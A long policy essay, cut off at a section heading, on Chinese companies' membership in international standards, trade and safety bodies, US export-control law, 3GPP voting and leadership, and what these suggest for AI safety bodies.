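# Chinese companies in global industry associations: what telecoms, chips, nuclear power, aviation and chemicals suggest for AI safety bodies

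## How industry bodies work and how governments can bar members

An industry body is an organisation whose members are companies or associations of companies. Some of these bodies write the technical specifications that let a phone made in Shenzhen work on a network in Spain. Others inspect nuclear plants, audit airlines or represent an industry to governments. Chinese companies have belonged to many of them for decades, alongside Western rivals. Since May 2019, when the US Commerce Department put the telecoms maker Huawei on an export blacklist called the Entity List, some of those memberships have created legal complications for the other members.

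The Frontier Model Forum, an AI safety body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has no Chinese member. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists six board members, who work for the four founding companies and for Amazon and Meta. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) cites unnamed people who say members also use the forum to share information about Chinese competitors that extract results from their models.

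### What members exchange

Industry bodies can usefully be sorted by what their members exchange, because that largely determines what a company loses by leaving and how much a government cares who else attends.

Standards bodies write technical specifications. Companies, and often universities and public agencies, send engineers to working groups, where they submit written proposals, debate them and agree on a text by consensus, usually with the option of a vote if they deadlock. 3GPP, the partnership of regional standards bodies that writes the specifications for mobile networks, works this way. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that keeps the Entity List, noted in its *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities in the Standards Setting or Development* (2019) that some bodies open their discussions to the public, some release only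 the finished standard and some release nothing. The sensitive discussions happen before the text is final, when engineers explain why their proposals work. A company that leaves can often still read the finished standard and build to it, but it loses the chance to influence the text and to get its own patented methods included, which would let it collect royalties from everyone who follows the standard.

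Certification bodies own a mark, such as the Wi-Fi logo, and license it for products that pass their tests. Nearly any manufacturer that pays can join, but a smaller group of leading companies tends to hold the board seats and decide what to test. Leaving harms a company sooner here, because shops and network operators may refuse products without the mark. Test results are commercially sensitive before a launch, though they reveal little about how products are made. Some manufacturers also hold "plugfests", confidential sessions where they test whether their unreleased products work with each other's. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) summarised one organisation's comment that two vendors at such a session typically share only what they need to find the cause of a mismatch.

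A trade association represents its industry to governments. Its members are companies or national associations, which pay dues, and a board of executives decides what positions the association will take. Little of this is secret. Competition law constrains members more than confidentiality does, because rivals who discuss prices or output at a meeting risk prosecution. A company that leaves loses its say in the association's positions and some contacts, but otherwise operates as before.

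Some industry bodies inspect their members, through peer review or audits. In peer review, staff from other members examine a member's operations. WANO, the World Association of Nuclear Operators, sends teams of experienced staff from other companies into power plants. In an audit, trained auditors check a company against a fixed list of requirements, as they do for IATA, the airlines' trade association. Members agree the criteria through their boards and committees, but the inspectors write the findings. Peer review reports are candid about weaknesses and normally stay confidential, because operators would admit much less if competitors or journalists could read them. An operator that leaves WANO loses this outside review of its plant. An airline that drops out of the audit may also lose the confidence of other airlines that would sell seats on its flights.

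The most sensitive information members share is confidential warnings about software flaws, attacks or near-accidents that the public hasn't yet heard about. Existing members usually vet newcomers, and the main decision is who may see which message. In computer security, senders commonly label each message under the Traffic Light Protocol, which ranges from red, for named recipients only, to clear, for anyone. One untrustworthy recipient can do real damage by exploiting a flaw before it is repaired. A member that leaves hears of attacks late, and the others lose the reports it would have sent.

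### How the Entity List works

The Entity List names foreign organisations and people to whom exporters may not send specified American goods, software or technology without a licence. It does not order anyone to expel them from an association. The US Bureau of Industry and Security first published it in February 1997 to flag buyers who might divert exports to weapons of mass destruction. The grounds for listing have since widened to any activity contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, according to the bureau's *Entity List FAQs* (2016, last updated November 2025). A company can be listed without having broken an export rule.

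Listing starts with a proposal from a government department. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury votes on each proposal, normally within 30 days. The officials need "reasonable cause to believe", on specific facts, that the organisation has taken part in such activity or poses a significant risk of doing so. Adding a name takes a majority vote, but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can block a removal unless it is overruled on appeal. A department that loses a vote can appeal through two higher committees to the President. The listed company may ask for removal in writing, but the restrictions stay in force during the review.

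Each entry on the list specifies which items need a licence and how BIS will judge applications, most often with a presumption of denial. Many entries cover every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), including EAR99, the large residual class of goods and know-how too ordinary to appear on the government's main control list. Exporters can send most EAR99 items to an unlisted Chinese company without a licence.

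The duty falls on the exporter, who risks civil or criminal penalties. A listed company can attend a meeting without breaking US rules, but its American colleagues may break them by sharing restricted information with it. BIS accepts that US companies can deal with listed entities, though it treats any transaction with them as a red flag. An industry body can in principle keep a listed company as a member, take its dues and count its vote. The Treasury's separate list of blocked persons is far harsher. It freezes assets and forbids nearly all dealings, so even a membership fee becomes a problem.

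### When a conversation is an export

US export law can apply to conversations because it covers "technology" as well as goods, meaning information that someone needs to develop, make or use a product. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the export regulations, technology is released when someone passes it to a foreigner orally or in writing, or when a foreigner learns it by inspecting an object. A release to a foreigner in the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country.

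An engineer from an American chipmaker would need a licence to explain an unpublished way of saving battery power to a closed working group in Vienna if an engineer from a listed Chinese company were present. BIS would probably refuse the licence. The regulations apply because the method is American information for developing a product, and explaining it aloud counts as releasing it. Moving the meeting to San Diego would change little, because releasing controlled technology to a listed company's representative there may also require a licence. A German colleague who later passed on the method would face the same problem, because technology of US origin stays subject to US rules wherever it is.

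The restriction applies only when American technology passes to the Chinese engineer, so the Americans may listen when he presents his own company's method. The law also does not cover discussions that contain no technology, such as electing a chair, setting a calendar or agreeing what to say to a regulator. Trade associations are therefore much less exposed than bodies whose members discuss designs.

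In its 2019 opinion, BIS said that companies doing standards work needed a licence to disclose controlled technology to a listed company in non-public working groups, teleconferences, emails, closed document stores or private demonstrations. This applied whether the body called itself an international standards organisation or a consortium.

### Why published material is different

Under *Part 734*, the regulations do not cover technology that is already available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for instance through a library, a website or an open conference. Controlling a document that anyone may download would not keep it from a listed company. BIS confirmed in 2024 that a body may charge for its standards, or give them only to members, as long as any interested member of the public could pay the dues and join.

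Work intended for publication is also exempt. This includes a manuscript sent to a journal's reviewers, if its authors mean it to become public on acceptance, and basic research that its authors are free to publish. If the company then decides to keep the results to itself, the regulations apply to them again.

That left standards bodies in a grey area, because their final texts were mostly public but their working meetings often were not. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, thought participants who understood the publication test could be confident about most standards activities. In Akin Gump's *Kevin Wolf Quoted by American Shipper on BIS Warning to US Exporters*, he also noted that many had hoped for guidance on the less clear cases but got a list of prohibited activities instead.

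Companies interpreted the 2019 opinion from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cautiously. BIS later acknowledged that American firms had stopped sharing information in international standards bodies, and that some bodies had come to see the United States as a poor place to meet. One organisation expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting where a listed company might appear. BIS withdrew the opinion in June 2020, when it issued a rule that let companies release low-level technology to Huawei in standards organisations. In September 2022 it extended the permission to other companies listed under the same provision as Huawei. But by then BIS had also begun to list companies under other provisions, which the permission did not cover. It listed more than 400 companies under those provisions between the 2020 rule and the middle of 2024.

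The July 2024 rule took a simpler approach, removing qualifying standards work from the regulations regardless of who takes part. To qualify, the technology must be lightly controlled, meaning that it is classified as EAR99, controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, or one of certain types of cryptography. BIS has since added some spacecraft technology. The work must also serve a standard that is already public or that the participants intend to publish. Testing products against a published standard qualifies, which resolved a concern of the certification bodies. BIS judged that losing American influence over standards was a far greater threat to national security than letting listed companies receive some low-level technology.

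The exemption defines a standard broadly. Any document that sets rules or guidelines for products or production methods, for common and repeated use, can be one, so a published set of safety practices might well qualify. Confidential exchanges fit less easily. Commenters had asked BIS to cover the sharing of information on emerging issues among members, and one complained that the existing limits kept it from receiving time-sensitive news of cyber incidents and vulnerabilities. Another pointed out that listed companies, many of them large, find flaws themselves and might withhold them if other members excluded those companies. The definition BIS adopted covers such exchanges only if they serve a standard. A warning about an unrepaired flaw also fails the publication test if its sender does not want it published, so the sender needs a licence if the warning contains controlled technology.

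Peer review raises a similar difficulty, because a foreign inspector may receive technology just by seeing how a machine works. For nuclear plants, other agencies largely handle this question. The Department of Energy controls exports of reactor technology, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls exports of reactor equipment.

### Kinds of Chinese member

A Chinese member of an industry body may be a private company, a state-owned company or an association. Private companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and Alibaba choose their own delegates and mostly take part for the same reasons as their Western rivals, to sell abroad and earn money from patents. State-owned companies such as China Mobile and the China National Nuclear Corporation also compete and make profits, but a central government agency holds the state's shares, and the Communist Party and the government pick the top executives.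 A ministry that wants such a company to vote a particular way can directly contact the people who cast its vote.

An association joins an international body on behalf of a whole industry. The China Semiconductor Industry Association sits in the World Semiconductor Council, a forum of chip industry associations, and the China Communications Standards Association is one of the regional bodies that make up 3GPP. Both work under the guidance of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which regulates their members. A reform that began in 2015 separated the staff and finances of many Chinese associations from those of their ministries, but policy guidance continued. These associations therefore fall between a lobby and an arm of industrial policy, and it can be hard for foreign counterparts to tell whether they are speaking for their members or for the government.

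Critics of mixed membership think these distinctions mean little. Private companies must also accommodate Party organisations, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation to support state intelligence work. Huawei denies that the law could oblige it to spy on customers. Even if the critics are right that the state can compel private companies to cooperate, that would not show that officials direct what the companies' engineers propose in working groups. That claim needs separate evidence.

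The Entity List does not distinguish between private and state-owned companies. A listing covers a company's branches but not its separately incorporated subsidiaries, unless one of them acts as a front, so a group with a listed parent can still hold a membership through an unlisted subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS moved to close that gap with a rule extending the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed parties. It suspended the rule within weeks, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* notes that Washington and Beijing had extended their trade truce to the same date.

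If the rule takes effect, a company owned 30 per cent by one listed company and 20 per cent by another will fall under the restrictions. This would affect state groups with many subsidiaries most. As worded, the ownership test would not cover an association, even one whose board was filled by listed companies, because an association has no shareholders. But an American who briefed a delegate employed by one of those companies would still need to check whether the briefing counted as an export.

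## Four views of what the record shows

US export law limits what Americans may tell some Chinese members, but it leaves most decisions about who may join to the industry bodies. People who have followed those decisions disagree about what they show. Trade groups and lawyers for standards bodies mostly think that open membership serves Western companies. Some members of Congress and analysts of Chinese industrial policy think it gives the Chinese government influence and information. Some researchers would decide whether to include Chinese companies separately for each kind of work a body does. Chinese ministries and state newspapers fault the exclusion of Chinese companies. These camps overlap, and some of the best evidence for each view comes from people who hold another.

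### Open membership serves Western companies

The argument for open membership is largely that when a government restricts it, that country's own participants are the ones who fall silent. After the 2019 listing, Huawei's engineers could go on presenting proposals, but their American colleagues hesitated to answer because export law applied to what the Americans said.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) came to accept this argument, and explained why when it issued its 2024 rule. It reasoned that engineers will keep writing standards with or without American companies, and that if those companies stay away, foreign rivals will set the benchmarks. American manufacturers would then have to redesign their products or lose sales. Officials could not simply take the empty seats, because companies and universities lead standards work in the United States and the government only advises.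 BIS's case for restricting fewer exports is more credible than the same case from a lobby group, because its job is to restrict them. But BIS drew largely on nine written comments about an earlier rule and on conversations with industry, and organisations that dislike a rule have reason to overstate its costs.

Lawyers for standards bodies had made the argument five years earlier. On 14 June 2019, the HDMI Forum, the SD Association and 24 other consortia, which are standards bodies that companies set up among themselves, asked the Commerce Secretary to exempt their work. The lawyers Brad Biddle, Arnold Brown, Russ Schlossbach and Andrew Updegrove drafted the letter, which appears with a commentary in *26 Consortia Request Department of Commerce to Exempt Standards Development* (2019). At the time Huawei took part in more than 400 standards bodies for information and communications technology,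 most of them based in the United States. Some consortia had suspended it as a precaution, while others had confined it to non-technical activities. The signatories feared that large companies shut out of American bodies would launch rival standards. One precedent was WAPI, a home-grown competitor to Wi-Fi that China had promoted about fifteen years earlier.

The commentary also argues that expelling Huawei would release it from a patent obligation that protects Western companies. A standards body typically asks each member either to disclose a relevant patent in time for the working group to write around it, or to license it to everyone on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms. A company outside the body has made no such promise. If Huawei owned a patent that every manufacturer turned out to need, it could, from outside, charge very high fees or refuse to license the patent to some competitors.

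Industry groups have made similar claims. The chief executive of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), which coordinates US standards work, wrote that abandoning American leadership posts would have a "devastating effect" on competitiveness (Hill 2019, *Standards bodies ask for clarity on Huawei interactions*). The US-China Business Council interviewed representatives of more than 30 member companies, and others in the field, for its report *China in International Standards Setting*. The council concluded that China's growing role had brought standards bodies "immense value", but also wanted governments to limit any distortions that role might cause.

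When BIS loosened its rules in September 2022, the law firm Gesmer Updegrove, where two of the letter's drafters work, told clients that most standards bodies could again let any listed company take part fully. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), the Wi-Fi Alliance welcomed the broader rule of 2024, while the Technology Trade Regulation Alliance agreed with its general approach but thought it was still too narrow. This sequence is the best evidence that open membership lasts, because the government eventually backed down, although several bodies had suspended Huawei and the matter took more than three years to settle.

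Supporters of open membership thus rely most on the 2019 suspensions. They say much less about China's vulnerability rules, which require companies to tell the government about software flaws they discover. According to the commentary on the consortia's letter, it would be "close to impossible" for Huawei to hide a back door in a standard, because a standard only describes a technique and engineers everywhere can read the text. That is a good argument for bodies that publish their work, but it does not help a body whose members warn each other about unrepaired flaws. BIS did not address this problem either, since it considered only the release of low-level technology.

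### Membership gives Beijing influence and information

Congressional bodies have worried about Chinese influence over standards for years, but not all of them have wanted Chinese companies excluded. In 2020 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, suggested a government committee to help companies and allies push their priorities in global standards organisations (GigaLaw, *Commission Urges U.S. to Take Bigger Role in Promoting Tech Against China*, 2020). In 2025 it wanted the United States to lead international standards for humanoid robots and other autonomous systems (ANSI, *U.S.-China Economic Security Review Commission Releases 2025 Report to Congress*, 2025). Both recommendations call for more American participation, which supporters of open membership also want.

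The House Select Committee on China has been more confrontational. In September 2025 its *Letter to Futurewei Technologies, Inc* accused the company, a US research subsidiary of Huawei, of "Standards Capture". The letter alleged that Futurewei had placed people linked to Huawei in leadership posts at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations telecoms agency, and at the IEEE, the engineers' association behind the Wi-Fi standard. In March 2026 the committee announced that its Republican chairman and senior Democrat had asked four officials, including the Commerce and Defense Secretaries, to act against Futurewei (House Select Committee on China 2026). Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Washington Free Beacon that Huawei "appears to be using" the subsidiary to advance its technical dominance in standards bodies.

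If the committee is right, restrictions on Huawei miss some of the people who speak for it, because a delegate with an American company's badge may draw little attention. But the letter is an accusation, and someone can hold a post without using it to change a standard.

Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic, who founded the consultancy Horizon Advisory, have made a broader argument from Chinese planning documents. In *China's quest to shape the world through standards setting*, de La Bruyère (2021) wrote that Beijing wants a standards system that entrenches the competitiveness of Chinese industry, rather than a neutral one in which engineers negotiate until equipment works together. She wrote that it sees trade agreements and its Belt and Road investments abroad as ways to spread its standards. She quoted a 2015 article in a provincial newspaper, Zhejiang Daily, claiming that whoever "obtains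 the standards gains the world". On this account, the private motives of Chinese engineers matter little, because the state decides the purpose of their work.

China does plan its work on standards. *China's rise as a standards power*, from the Dutch international relations institute Clingendael, describes a system in which many state bodies share the work and develop national and international standards together. But official plans and newspaper slogans are evidence of ambition rather than success. Wilson, in *China Standards 2035 and the Plan for World Domination*, warned against confusing proclamations with real risks. She worked for the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members sell in China, so she had reason to calm the debate.

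The fullest reply comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Its *America's National Security Concerns Over China Shouldn't Imperil Its Leadership* (2023) argues that the chair of a standards committee can decide who speaks and when, but cannot order anyone to vote for a proposal. Proposal counts are also misleading, because Chinese incentive schemes reward companies for submitting them. Delegates to the ITU have reportedly presented many poor proposals, some copied from the internet or split into several parts to raise the total. Other members then spend days explaining why these should not proceed, sometimes while their submitters make no attempt to defend them. ITIF cites an estimate that China accounts for only 1.8 per cent of international technical standards. In its view, influence comes from submitting a well-developed draft early,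 since later negotiation starts from that text.

ITIF still concedes that Beijing's ability to coordinate and direct Chinese delegates "raises legitimate concerns". BIS made a similar concession in 2024, when it referred to adversarial countries that coordinate and subsidise their companies' standards work. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether that coordination changes what standards bodies adopt. Tom Barrett of the University of Sydney's United States Studies Centre points out in *Report calls for reinforcing international standards bodies* that American and allied involvement fell while China's share of leadership roles grew. He recommends reforming the bodies and supporting the technical experts who attend them.

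The argument about information is stronger because it does not depend on guessing what delegates intend. Chinese rules from 2021 require companies to report newly discovered software flaws to MIIT, the industry ministry, within 48 hours. In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how this information could reach organisations that work for China's intelligence services. A company with no wish to spy would still have to report the flaws. These rules are therefore the best case for limiting Chinese membership, stronger than anything critics have shown about Huawei's role in standards.

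The 2019 suspensions are the hardest case for them. Six Republican senators complained in a letter published by Senator Marco Rubio's office (2020) that uncertainty over the export rules was keeping American companies from taking a full part in 5G standards bodies. The signatories included Rubio and Tom Cotton, two of the Senate's sharpest critics of Beijing. The senators warned that Huawei was "well positioned to fill any gaps" this left, and asked four cabinet secretaries to confirm that the rules did not restrict standards work. Schwartz (2020) noted in *Standards Bodies Are Under Friendly Fire in the War on Huawei* that the uncertainty also made international standards less likely to reflect American companies' preferences.

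### It depends on what members exchange

The senators' view and Cary's are compatible, because a body could invite a Chinese company to help with public standards but exclude it from secret warnings. BIS already makes roughly this distinction, since its 2024 exemption covers work on published standards but few confidential exchanges.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has studied the same problem with nuclear weapons, where the stakes were much higher. During and after the Cold War, American officials had to decide whether to help other nuclear powers, including rivals, prevent accidental or unauthorised use of their weapons. In a 2024 article, Ding argued that the answer depended partly on the technology. A government can share a simple safety idea in a conversation or a paper, but sharing a complex device requires engineers to work together for longer,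 reveal more about their own weapons and trust each other more. Sharing safety technology with a rival can therefore be sensible in some cases and too dangerous in others, even when both governments want fewer accidents.

Ben Bucknall and co-authors applied similar reasoning to AI research in their 2025 paper *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* For each area, they asked whether joint work might advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a participant an opportunity to do harm. Two areas seemed suitable: verification, meaning ways to check that a developer or country is keeping its promises, and shared protocols for safety work. Shih, Song and colleagues have since taken up verification in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026). The twelve authors, including Ding, are a mix of Chinese and Western researchers. They turn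 broad goals into checkable claims, then consider how to check them through oversight, proofs and infrastructure. They caution that these methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

Public promises are easier still, because companies need to exchange almost nothing confidential to make them. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, compared the Seoul Commitments with a set that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul Commitments at a summit in May 2024, and most leading Western developers signed them. The two sets use similar and sometimes identical wording on such matters as testing models for severe threats and being open about the models' limits. One important difference is that the Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and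 decide what they would do if a model crossed one, whereas the Chinese text said more about data security and open-source models.

WANO's peer reviews of nuclear plants are the most encouraging case for people who want to decide function by function. The reviewers look at how people run a plant, which rivals can discuss without teaching each other how to design a reactor.

Dividing a body's work is difficult. The 26 consortia complained that confining Huawei to non-technical activities made their work less effective and American bodies less attractive to foreign companies. A standards body that commented on the 2022 rule said that to separate exempt work from everything else, international bodies would have to reorganise their groups and pay someone to monitor what members told each other. Another commenter pointed out that large companies can afford such precautions more easily than small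 ones. If Ding is right that complex exchanges need trust, separation may also do harm over time, because engineers who never meet over harmless work will have no relationship to rely on when something dangerous happens.

The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, helped create a scheme for testing the security of network equipment. Huawei products passed, but several Western governments banned Huawei from their 5G networks anyway. The tests did not require anyone to reveal dangerous secrets, so Chinese participation was reasonable by the standards of this approach. But the governments were concerned about who would control the supplier in a future crisis, which the tests did not measure. Sorting functions by sensitivity can show whether an exchange is safe, but not whether outsiders will trust its result.

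### Exclusion is the problem

Chinese officials and state media reject the premise that Western members should choose which functions to open. They had occasion to say so in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of the most advanced AI models and for tighter curbs on Chinese developers to preserve the American lead. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI backed the slowdown.

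In a 14 September editorial, the state-owned newspaper China Daily compared the proposed coordination to "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced" and said a global AI-safety framework without China "is not quite global". CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* quotes the editorial alongside other Chinese reactions. The Global Times, another state newspaper, had argued the day before that keeping China out of AI innovation would raise the risk of losing control of the technology. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for "open and inclusive" development and criticised what he described as fearmongering.

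China Daily also accused the three companies of trying to blunt China's progress, win favourable policies at home and keep investors enthusiastic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Those motives are hard to prove or disprove, but the complaint about the club does not depend on them. ITIF, which was defending American interests, argued that whoever writes the first good draft shapes everything that follows. If so, a company invited after others have settled the rules has lost most of its chance to influence them, even if it has an equal vote.

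Beijing did not deny the danger either. On the day of the editorial, a Chinese standards body released an updated AI safety framework that mentioned a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to build better AI. The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call* points out that Amodei had cited the same dynamic. Two days later the People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper, accused Washington of double standards over distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's output. But the newspaper also said China was willing to hold "constructive and professional" talks with the United States, according to The Straits Times' *AI is not a ‘monopoly of great powers’, China’s top newspaper says* (2026).

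Sixteen Chinese scientific societies, in fields from automation to computer science, took a similar line earlier in 2026, when they issued a joint document opposing "academic barriers" and exclusive "small circles". CoinGeek's *Chinese groups push for neutral global AI governance*, which relays the state news agency Xinhua, connects the document to a dispute over NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and the effect of US sanctions on which Chinese scholars could submit or review papers. The societies belong to the China Association for Science and Technology, which the Communist Party leads, so the document is not independent evidence of what Chinese researchers think.

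The 2019 suspensions are the best precedent for this argument. Standards bodies suspended or restricted Huawei because they feared an American law, without accusing it of breaking their own rules, and it protested to many of them. The Seoul Commitments fit the argument less well, because the Chinese companies that didn't sign were not shut out. Singer reports that the commitments' creators approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only one Chinese developer, Zhipu, signed. Seven months later, 17 companies signed a Chinese version organised by an industry alliance under MIIT's guidance.

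Critics of Beijing could conclude that the companies had been waiting for official permission. Singer argues, more charitably, that Chinese institutions often launch a domestic version of an international idea before joining the international one, because an idea needs Chinese roots to have lasting legitimacy at home. Both explanations could be true, and under either one, an AI safety body that wants Chinese members may need to involve them, and perhaps their regulators, before it finishes its rules.

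Chinese companies' conduct after 2019 is the strongest evidence against the charge of exclusion. ITIF reports that several of them set up standards efforts in China that duplicated international ones, and that many of these were closed to non-Chinese participants. It thinks Beijing's complaint of American hypocrisy was fair, but that the two cases were not equivalent because China closed its system on purpose, while the United States did so by mistake. A 2019 Chinese law opened technical committees to foreign companies, and if they gain real influence there, Beijing's objections to closed bodies will be more credible.

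### Where the views part

The four groups disagree mainly on eight questions. For most of these, at least one case provides direct evidence, and no group's view is well supported on all eight.

- **Influence.** Does a large number of delegates, proposals and chairs let Chinese companies decide what a body adopts? Critics usually count posts, while their opponents look at which proposals succeed. Huawei's record in mobile standards offers evidence of both kinds.
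- **Law.** Does a government blacklist force a body to expel a member, or only restrict what some members may tell it? The 2019 suspensions show how differently lawyers answered when the penalties were severe and the rules unclear.
- **Trust in equipment.** Can a body with Chinese and Western members vouch for one member's products? The GSMA's scheme could produce sound test results without persuading a government that fears the supplier itself.
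- **Lobbying under export controls.** Can companies keep petitioning governments together while those governments restrict trade between them? The World Semiconductor Council has had to try. If it manages to agree only on uncontroversial matters, critics and supporters will both claim it as evidence.
- **Confidentiality.** Can members keep a secret when the law requires one of them to report it to a ministry? Supporters of open membership need an answer to China's vulnerability rules, and so does anyone who hopes to share warnings about flaws in AI models.
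- **Inspection.** Will competitors let each other's staff examine their operations and write candidly about what they find? Nuclear operators do, under conditions that other industries may lack. Airlines rely on trained auditors and pooled accident data, which raises the further problem of moving safety records across borders.
- **Effect on safety.** Does joining make a company behave better? This question matters to everyone, because if membership changes little, exclusion costs little too. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary safety programme, is old enough for researchers to have measured its results.
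- **Result of exclusion.** Do companies that lose their seats change their conduct, or build a rival body? The senators and the consortia's lawyers both expected rivals to gain. Whether the bodies that Chinese companies have founded since then compete with the older ones or merely sit beside them is a matter of fact.

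## Huawei in mobile standards: does leadership mean control?

Critics who say that China has captured a standards body usually have Huawei and 3GPP in mind. Huawei sends large delegations to 3GPP, owns many of the patents that 5G equipment relies on, and has delegates chairing some of the groups that write the specifications. How much power this gives the company depends on how those groups reach decisions.

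### How 3GPP decides

3GPP is a joint project of seven standards organisations and has no legal identity of its own. The partners are ETSI in Europe, ATIS in the United States, CCSA in China, TTA in South Korea, TSDSI in India, and ARIB and TTC in Japan. A company joins through one of them. Under the working procedures in force since January (3GPP, 2026), any member of a partner organisation can join if it is willing to contribute to the work and, as far as feasible, use the results.

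Engineers from these companies meet in 15 working groups, which report to three plenary groups: one for radio, one for the core network and terminals, and one for services and overall design. They work by consensus, which in 3GPP means that no important group with a stake in the decision keeps opposing it on a substantial issue, even if support is not unanimous.

If the talks fail, the chair can call a vote. Each voting member has one vote, and a proposal passes with 71 per cent of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. If 100 members cast votes, a proposal needs 71, so 30 opponents can block it. If 40 of those members abstain instead, it needs 43 of the remaining 60 votes, so 18 opponents can block it. A company that could count on 30 votes out of 100 could therefore block a decision, but it would need 41 more to pass a proposal of its own.

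Large companies can gain extra votes because each subsidiary that joins counts as a separate member. Suppose 80 members favour a proposal and 20 oppose it. If one opponent registers 13 subsidiaries, support drops to 80 of 113 votes, or 70.8 per cent, and the proposal fails, although no independent company has changed its mind. If a supporter then registers 13 subsidiaries of its own, support rises to 93 of 126 votes, or 73.8 per cent, and the proposal passes. Adding votes this way costs money, because members earn and keep their votes by sending delegates to regular meetings, and a delegate can represent only one member at a time.

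In February 2024, 3GPP limited each corporate group to 16 votes in a ballot, with no more than 8 from subsidiaries that joined through the same partner. A group casting all 16 votes can block a proposal alone only if 55 or fewer members vote. If 100 members vote, it needs 14 more votes from other companies. But the rules define a group by its consolidated accounts, so China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom presumably count as three groups, even though the Chinese state controls all of them. Together they could cast 48 votes if each had enough qualifying subsidiaries. The cap therefore limits Huawei more than it would limit a government that told several companies how to vote.

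A chair judges whether the group has reached consensus, decides whether to call a vote and words the question. If the group must choose between two options, the chair also decides which to put first, which can determine the outcome when most members would accept either. Members who think a chair is biased can have their objection recorded and appeal to the coordination group, where each of the seven partners has one vote. If all seven vote there, five must agree, so the Chinese partner cannot block a decision on its own. Members can also dismiss a chair by secret ballot. Chairs serve two-year terms, normally no more than two in a row unless nobody else stands.

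3GPP seldom votes on technology. *Elections and Technical Votes* lists about 160 ballots between March 2021 and May 2025, and all but 17 were elections of chairs and vice-chairs. Some of the 17 concerned "working agreements", provisional decisions that let a large majority go ahead despite a few determined opponents, who can then demand a vote. If the agreement fails to win 71 per cent, the group has to undo the changes it made on that basis. The possibility of a vote usually matters more than the vote itself, because engineers who know they have only 60 per cent support have a reason to compromise.

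### Contributions, patents and chairs

People usually measure Huawei's influence by counting its proposals, patents or official posts. By most counts it has submitted more 5G proposals than any other company. But the number of proposals is a poor guide to how many the working groups adopted, or even discussed. At a meeting in August 2016, the working group responsible for the physical radio link considered 41 documents on error correction and did not consider another 56. Several companies often sign the same proposal, and some proposals only comment on others.

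Patents are more directly tied to revenue. In counts made around 2021, Huawei typically ranked first, with about 15 per cent of the patent families that companies had declared as possibly essential to 5G. A patent is essential if nobody can follow the standard without using it. Companies make these declarations themselves, and no official checks them. They have good reason to include doubtful patents, since failing to declare a patent may cause legal trouble later and a long list helps in royalty negotiations. Even an essential patent may cover a minor feature. ABI Research's *5G NR Coding Schemes*, which counted patents on 5G's error-correcting codes, warns that its results are indicative only, especially on whether a patent is essential.

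Official posts are the easiest to count. 3GPP (2025) listed the employers of all 18 chairs and 38 vice-chairs in November 2025, after a year in which members had filled most of the posts. The posts divide as follows by the location of the employer's headquarters.

| Headquarters | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| China | 5 | 14 |
| Europe | 4 | 10 |
| United States | 6 | 6 |
| South Korea | 3 | 4 |
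| Japan | 0 | 4 |

Chinese companies held about a third of the posts, more than those of any other country. Fifteen of the 18 groups had at least one Chinese official, though none had only Chinese ones. Huawei held four posts, as many as Qualcomm and two fewer than Samsung. It chaired the plenary for the core network and terminals and a working group on network management, and it had two vice-chairs. The American chairs include one from Motorola Mobility, which Lenovo owns. Counting that chair as Chinese would give six Chinese chairs and five American ones. An engineer from Qualcomm took over the Motorola Mobility chair's post in August 2026, according to 3GPP's list of officials.

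Since February 2025, 3GPP has had stricter rules against concentrating these posts. At most two of a working group's three officials may come from companies with the same home partner. A group that has had two such officials for four years must have no more than one for the next four, unless nobody else stands. Each corporate group must also state which partner represents its headquarters, so that a company cannot avoid the limits by registering through a different one. For example, a vice-chair from CATT, a Chinese state-owned research company, is registered through ETSI, but 3GPP now counts the post as Chinese.

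Other countries also treat the posts as national assets. In March 2025, Samsung engineer Younsun Kim won the chair of the radio plenary and an LG engineer became a vice-chair of the services plenary. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Produces First Chairperson for 3GPP Technical Plenary* reported that South Korea had secured influence over 6G. Kim will serve until March 2027, according to TelecomTV's *TSG RAN elects its new leadership team* (2025), so he will oversee much of the early work on 6G radio. An engineer from China Mobile's design institute chairs the working group under him on the physical radio link.

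These counts do not show whether a company got something other members did not want. Finding this out requires following a disputed decision from the first proposals to the final text. The best-known such decision took place in the second half of 2016.

### The choice of channel codes in 2016

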